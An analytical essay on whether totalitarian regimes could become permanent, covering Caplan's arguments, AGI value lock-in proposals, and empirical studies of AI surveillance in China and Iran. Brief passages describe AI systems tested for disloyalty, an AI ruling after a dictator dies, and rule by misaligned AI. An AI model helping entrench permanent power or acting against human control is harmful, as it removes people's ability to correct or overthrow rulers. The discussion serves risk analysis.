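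Economic problems and rivalry within the elite also contributed to the Soviet collapse. Oil prices roughly halved in 1986, which cut the government's foreign earnings while it was importing large amounts of grain. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, took over more and more of the Soviet government's powers, and in December 1991 he and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union. Caplan also gives little weight to popular resistance. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, lists it alongside war and failed succession as a typical cause of collapse. In Poland, the Solidarity trade union survived martial law and won nearly every seat it could contest in the 1989 election.

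None of this refutes Caplan, because Stalin's government survived far worse economic conditions and would have crushed a movement like Solidarity at once. Most likely, a change of leaders made the Soviet system vulnerable, and other pressures then brought it down.

Caplan later gave another reason leaders soften, and it weakens his case about world government. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a post on Orwell, he wrote that revolutions bring bloodthirsty believers to power, while established regimes attract cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. The same could happen in a world state with no free country to compare it to. Its rulers might keep power but stop the mass killing, as Stalin's successors did.

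The Chinese Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet party did. It gave up collective farms, central planning and permanent class struggle but kept its monopoly on power. A ruling group can therefore outlast its own policies. In a podcast interview, *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Caplan called China authoritarian and no longer totalitarian, and said authoritarianism worried him much less than totalitarianism.

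In his 2008 chapter, he explains that such a regime may last because many authoritarian governments provide reasonable prosperity, so contact with other countries does little harm to morale. Egorov and Sonin (2024) report that authoritarian countries' share of the world economy has been rising, largely because of China. Comparison with free countries threatens a dictatorship only while those countries look better to its officials.

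North Korea is evidence for Caplan's argument about succession but against his argument about isolation. The Kims have passed power from father to son twice without liberalising, and Caplan told Wiblin that he was almost ready to bet that Kim Jong-un would rule until his death. The country has fallen very far behind South Korea, yet nobody has overthrown its government, partly because nuclear weapons and Chinese protection make an attack too dangerous. Kim reportedly went to school in Switzerland, so seeing a rich democracy doesn't always lead a ruler to liberalise, especially one who might not survive losing power. Albania, Caplan's other example of an isolated state, abandoned communism within seven years of its dictator's death.

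Life extension might help rulers less than Caplan expects. He told Wiblin there was an 80% chance that Stalin would still be in power if Soviet research on immortality had succeeded. But the researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, because many lose power in other ways first. Caplan replied that fully totalitarian rulers are different, and that of his examples only Pol Pot in Cambodia fell before he died. That sample is very small, and it counts Hitler, who killed himself when he had lost the war, as a ruler who kept power until he died.

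### How AGI could replace the successor

Caplan barely mentions AI in his chapter. Bostrom had suggested that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate the rest, and Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications would prevent that country from keeping a monopoly for long enough. Caplan (2017) called the fear that AI itself will turn on humanity "fanciful" and made a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning of this danger. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

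Caplan's later post *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except* is about a film with a murderous robot. In it, he predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, will obey its owners because customers want obedience. He also expects manufacturers to make robots refuse to commit violence, except for robots used in security, law enforcement and the military.

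If Caplan is right about obedience, his argument about succession becomes more alarming, because a dictator could replace the people who might lose faith. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines this possibility and argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

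To become permanent, a regime would first have to preserve its values. A written constitution records only a few of its authors' opinions, so later readers have to guess the rest. With AGI, people could store a whole mind, human or artificial, and ask it about cases nobody had foreseen. Computers can also correct errors made when data is copied. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption. If the computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to about 0.03%, and with five copies to about 0.001%.

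The institution would then have to act on those values. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and officials who have wishes of their own. AGI systems could do all the work of these people, and their owners could test them in simulated emergencies, inspect their reasoning and reset them often. If a system's values seemed to change as it learned, the institution could restart the original version and ask it to judge. A majority vote among many systems would correct random changes in individual systems, but not a fault they all shared. A very cautious institution could forbid any thinking that might alter its values, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

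Finally, the regime would have to stop anyone from interfering. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could build far more loyal machines than its opponents had and prevent them from arming. It could survive natural disasters by keeping copies of everything in many places. The main threats it might not withstand are alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

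This would remove the succession problem as Caplan describes it. AGI systems do not age, and the institution could test each one for disloyalty before giving it power. A human ruler could still change his mind, unless he had designed the system to resist him as well.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are arguing about what is possible under strong assumptions. They assume that AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, that its makers have solved alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals they intend), and that the institution has, at least for a time, unchallenged economic and military power. They are confident about preserving values and preventing interference, but less confident about carrying the values out, because they cannot rule out every way in which an AI's values might change. They add that if people keep building more capable AI without solving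 alignment, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

The hardest assumption to accept is that a regime could gain unchallenged power. It would have to do so before AI could protect its rule, and rivals who knew that defeat might be permanent would have strong reason to resist. 80,000 Hours calls the whole task "a tall order".

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events within the lifetimes of people now alive will shape the very long-term future. In his account, this could begin in one country, without a world government. That country could use AGI to enforce its constitution at home, and could keep doing so if weapons favoured defence over attack. In one of his examples, Stalin uploads his mind or trains an AI to imitate it, then fills the Politburo, the police and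 the army with copies of himself. A future dictator could also design citizens who approved of him. He would then not need terror or close supervision, so the regime would not have to be totalitarian.

MacAskill also describes how a regime could gradually become permanent. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A regime's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether its risk of losing power falls over time. With a steady 1% risk each year, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the risk were instead 10% over the first ten years, 5% over the next 20 and 2.5% over the next 40, and kept halving as the periods doubled, the regime would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

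The argument that permanent totalitarian rule is likely is less convincing than the argument that it is possible. MacAskill points out that rulers have constantly tried to entrench their power and beliefs, as when Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. But lasting success is much rarer. The Catholic Church wiped out the Cathars, but three centuries later it lost much of northern Europe to Protestantism.

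MacAskill argues that earlier rulers died and could not control their successors, and that AGI would change this. He also expects AI to improve so quickly that even a small lead could become decisive, while Caplan expected rivals to catch up. Whether one country could ever gain unchallenged power depends largely on which of them is right.

### Is lock-in wrong even when the values are good?

People who think lock-in is bad only when the values are bad can point to slavery, since few would object if it became impossible for ever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that some basic human rights may be worth making permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in something worse. MacAskill adds that it might seem reckless not to lock in one's values, since a fascist regime could take over later. Change is also not always progress, because values can spread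 when the people who hold them win a war or have a better weapon. A society that keeps all its values open to change can lose the good ones.

The opposing argument is that people who make their values permanent also make their unnoticed mistakes permanent. MacAskill compares an AGI that guards a constitution to the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton interpreting the American one. Madison owned slaves. The constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and that clause could not be amended before then. Americans abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war, because most of the text could be amended and later generations disagreed with its authors. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need both new people who do not simply inherit their elders' views and open debate with critics, whom a dictator does not have to face.

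One compromise is to lock in a process for making changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. But someone would have to decide who may vote, including whether AI systems may, and what counts as reflection. Those decisions could become permanent too.

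MacAskill also points out that a fascist could use the argument from recklessness to protect his regime from democracy. If every side can use an argument for its own values, it cannot show whose values deserve to last. The advantage of leaving room for correction is that nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. That advantage matters least for narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on abolishing elections, because these leave later generations free to change almost everything else.

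## Can AI surveillance keep a regime in power?

Facial recognition has probably helped the Chinese police prevent protests. It is much less certain that AI surveillance keeps governments in power for longer, and even less certain that it could keep one in power permanently.

According to 80,000 Hours, surveillance and advanced lie detection could help a regime find resistance movements before they became a threat, and autonomous weapons could let one person control a whole army. A government with much better AI than its rivals could dominate them, and an AI could go on ruling after the dictator died. Even so, 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It estimates that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to entrench himself would have only a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

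In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word warning (Fortune, 2026). In a passage quoted in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, he argues that dictators depend on human enforcers, but "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". A government that used AI instead would not face those limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools that worry Amodei: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI. Nearly all the measured evidence on these tools concerns surveillance.

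### What would AI have to do?

Popular revolt has become a more common way for dictatorships to fall. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) report in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that coups removed about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests removed 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups removed only 9% and protests removed 23%. To prevent a revolt, a government would have to use AI to find the organisers before a crowd gathered, or to frighten enough people into staying at home, because identifying protesters' faces afterwards helps only if the government is still in office.

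Preventing coups and defections is harder, because AI would have to detect disloyalty among officials who know how the surveillance works and may even run it. It might identify the hidden sceptics in Caplan's argument from their private messages. Surveillance could also reduce defections indirectly. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action*, a report from the United States Institute of Peace, argues that digital control gives peaceful protesters fewer chances to win over the regime's loyalists.

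Soldiers and police can refuse orders, as Soviet troops did in Moscow in August 1991. To prevent this, AI would have to watch them so closely that none dared to refuse, or do their work itself.

Surveillance at home does little against a foreign army or sanctions. For that, a regime would need the military and economic lead that 80,000 Hours imagines. A dictator can also buy surveillance technology from abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) find that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home. Their institutions tend to deteriorate at about the same time, though this does not show that the imports are the cause. The buyer also needs a competent police force. Steven Feldstein, writing for USIP, argues that digital tools can transform control in states with strong security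 agencies, such as China and Russia, and contrasts these with Bangladesh and Uganda, whose forces lack discipline.

### Fewer protests and more arrests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local police forces bought. Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would therefore be misleading, since the places with the most AI would also be those with the most unrest.

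The researchers used the weather to get round this. When unrest breaks out somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also occurs in a particular city. The researchers measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest, and compared places with a lot of police AI to places with little. One standard deviation more police AI, a typical difference between places, cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half.

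AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no measurable difference to protests. This counts against the idea that well-run cities simply buy more technology and have fewer protests. But the police still chose where to buy AI, and the basic result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level once the researchers allow for population. The researchers do not believe that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

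They also found that repression helps the industry grow. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. If those products make the police more effective, the regime and its suppliers strengthen each other.

Cameras seem to achieve little without software that can identify people. *AI-tocracy* found that cameras alone had no effect. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras and compared the map with data on 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a few streets away.

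Surveillance also depends on the people who respond to it. The political scientist Minxin Pei, interviewed by Cheung (2024) about his book *The Sentinel State*, argues that control in China depends more on the party's human network than on facial recognition. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes how some cities now monitor that network, drawing on research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on 51,611 government contracts. Many Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who keep an eye on a set of households and settle disputes. Some cities now track these workers by phone and make them upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Protests fell in cities that adopted such monitoring. These cities may differ from others in other ways, but the result suggests that a government can use technology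 to make reluctant employees do their jobs.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studies the Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population databases, identity checks, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. If a petitioner on the police blacklist books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Counties that got the system early spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than counties that did not, depending on the method. After pilot counties installed street cameras, they had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, nearly doubling the number from an average of 0.13. Their welfare spending grew more slowly.

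Xu argues that a government that cannot tell its opponents apart has to buy off the whole population with public services, but once it can identify the most determined opponents, jailing them is cheaper. By 2017 the gap in prisoner numbers had closed. The police may have already jailed most dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide, which would mean the system was useful only for a limited time. The data don't show which explanation is right.

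### Does surveillance lengthen a regime's life?

Frantz and colleagues tested this with a measure broader than AI, combining experts' ratings of how far each dictatorship censored, monitored and shut down the internet and social media between 2001 and 2017. When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest that year fell by four to six percentage points, from a base of 58%. Torture and political killings increased as the score rose. In Egypt, the government hacked dissidents' phones and then arrested at least 33 opposition figures.

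The results on survival are mixed. Dictatorships with a score one unit higher were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with an average risk of about 3.8%. But this result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within each regime, the effect was close to zero. The data included only 41 collapses, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

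If the 1.3-point difference is real, surveillance could add years to a dictatorship, which would matter greatly to the people living under it. A regime with a steady 3.8% annual risk of losing power has an even chance of lasting 18 years, while one with a 2.5% risk has an even chance of lasting 27. The lower risk also raises the chance of lasting a century from about 2% to 8%. But it makes permanent rule hardly any more likely, since the chance of lasting 1,000 years is still only about one in 100 billion. No study has found a regime whose risk keeps falling towards zero, as in MacAskill's "escape velocity".

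### How many innocent people would AI flag?

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI will never give a dictator the control he wants. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone. If the threshold is low, the system flags many harmless people (false positives), and if it is high, the system misses real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, most of the people the system flags will be innocent, even if it is very accurate.

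In a city of a million people with 100 real threats, a system that is 99% accurate for both threats and innocent people would flag 99 of the threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 100 would be a real threat. Applied to all 1.4 billion people in China, the same system would wrongly flag about 14 million.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because the number of false alarms depends on the error rate as well as on how rare the threats are. A second check can also remove most of them:

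| System | Threats flagged | Innocents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 99 | 9,999 |
| One check, 99.9% accurate | 100 | 1,000 |
| One check, 99.99% accurate | 100 | 100 |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 98 | 100 |
| Three independent checks, each 99% accurate | 97 | 1 |

(The last two rows assume that the police act only on people whom every check has flagged.)

Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that alerts pile up faster than human reviewers can read them. A language model could do much of that reading. It could go through a flagged person's messages and recognize when a joke or mistaken identity had caused the alert, and thousands of such reviews would be affordable. The dictator would still have to trade off false alarms against missed threats, but there might be too few errors for the choice to matter much.

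This reply assumes that the checks are independent, but checks that use the same messages and phone records will tend to make the same mistakes. If one in ten of the original false alarms came from misleading data that caused the same error in every check, about 1,000 innocent people would still be on the list however many checks were run.

It is also unclear what 99.99% accuracy would mean for a political prediction. Engineers can test facial recognition on photographs of people whose names they know, but nobody has a list of the people who will organise a protest next year, and many of those people don't yet know they will. If the police detain everyone the system flags, they never find out who would have stayed at home, so they cannot measure its errors or train it to make fewer. Better AI may therefore identify known people accurately long before it can accurately predict new opponents.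 Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known people. Moscow's metro cameras, for example, identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019.

How much a false positive harms the regime depends on what the police do next. Jailing 9,999 innocent people in one city would cause fury and teach everyone else that obedience does not keep them safe. Watching the same people more closely, or blocking their train tickets for a week, would cause much less trouble. Some regimes have survived appalling errors. Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, most of them guilty of nothing, and he ruled for another 15 years. But the victims included many of the army's experienced officers, and their loss weakened the Soviet Union when Germany invaded in 1941.

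### How people and officials adapt

Even an accurate surveillance system becomes less accurate once people know about it, because they change the behaviour it was trained on. They leave their phones at home, invent code words and move from public posts to private chats. The police can retrain the system, but people can change their habits again. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a contest that the state can never win permanently.

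Evasion also hampers the opposition, though. An organiser who speaks in code and carries no phone will find it hard to reach the strangers a mass movement needs. A government that drives its opponents into small private groups has achieved much of what it wanted, even if it has identified none of them.

Fear of surveillance may control people more than the technology itself does. People censor themselves because someone might be watching. This costs the government little, but it hides what people really think, so rulers can mistake silence for support. The fear can also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people more compliant in everyday life, but the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider the risks of disobeying.

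Officials distort the data too. Local officials have a reason to hide incidents when their superiors demand stability, and to exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software may overstate how well it works. The tracking that Zhang studied can prove that a grid worker walked the route, but it is much less able to prove that the worker honestly reported what people said. A central government could reduce its dependence on local reports by having AI read citizens' messages directly, but people who knew their messages might be read might censor themselves.

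### China in 2022 and Iran in 2026

During the pandemic, a "health code" on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine that person to home. Some people got red codes without explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The tactic achieved its immediate aim, but it also showed the whole country that officials could use a health measure against anyone they chose.

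That October a protester hung banners attacking the "dictator" from a bridge in Beijing. In November crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to find. The government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions on 7 December, then detained or put pressure on some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this swing from rigid control to sudden retreat "threshold whiplash". The term describes the politics well, but the health code is a poor test of predictive AI because it mainly applied rules about infection and travel, and because the government was also facing economic strain and an exhausted bureaucracy.

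After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who did not cover their hair, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died.

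Surveillance failed to prevent mass protests in China and Iran, yet both governments survived. A regime does not need to foresee every revolt if it can defeat the ones that happen. The two cases are therefore strong evidence that surveillance does not make a state all-seeing, but only weak evidence that such a state cannot last. They also do not show that AI saved either government, since China's leaders gave up the policy that people hated most and Iran's relied on security forces willing to shoot protesters.

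### Who would carry out the orders?

Lian (2026) stresses in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not enforce anything. Someone still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's use of foreign militias is an old solution, since foreigners are less likely to have friends or relatives in the crowds they police.

So far AI has changed police work more than it has replaced the police. *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression was associated with more physical violence, which people still have to carry out.

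Amodei warns of a further step, in which machines would break up crowds, make arrests and guard prisons. No government has replaced its police and army in this way, so there is no record of how well it would work. If it did work, a regime that now has to persuade thousands of soldiers to fire on a crowd would need the cooperation of only a few commanders and engineers. That would remove one of the oldest limits on dictators and make past revolutions a poor guide to future ones.

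The few people able to control the software would be far more dangerous to the dictator than any ordinary soldier, because they could control the whole army. He could protect himself by building machines that obeyed only him, but his rule would then depend on their obedience, and he would have no loyal army to fall back on if they stopped obeying.
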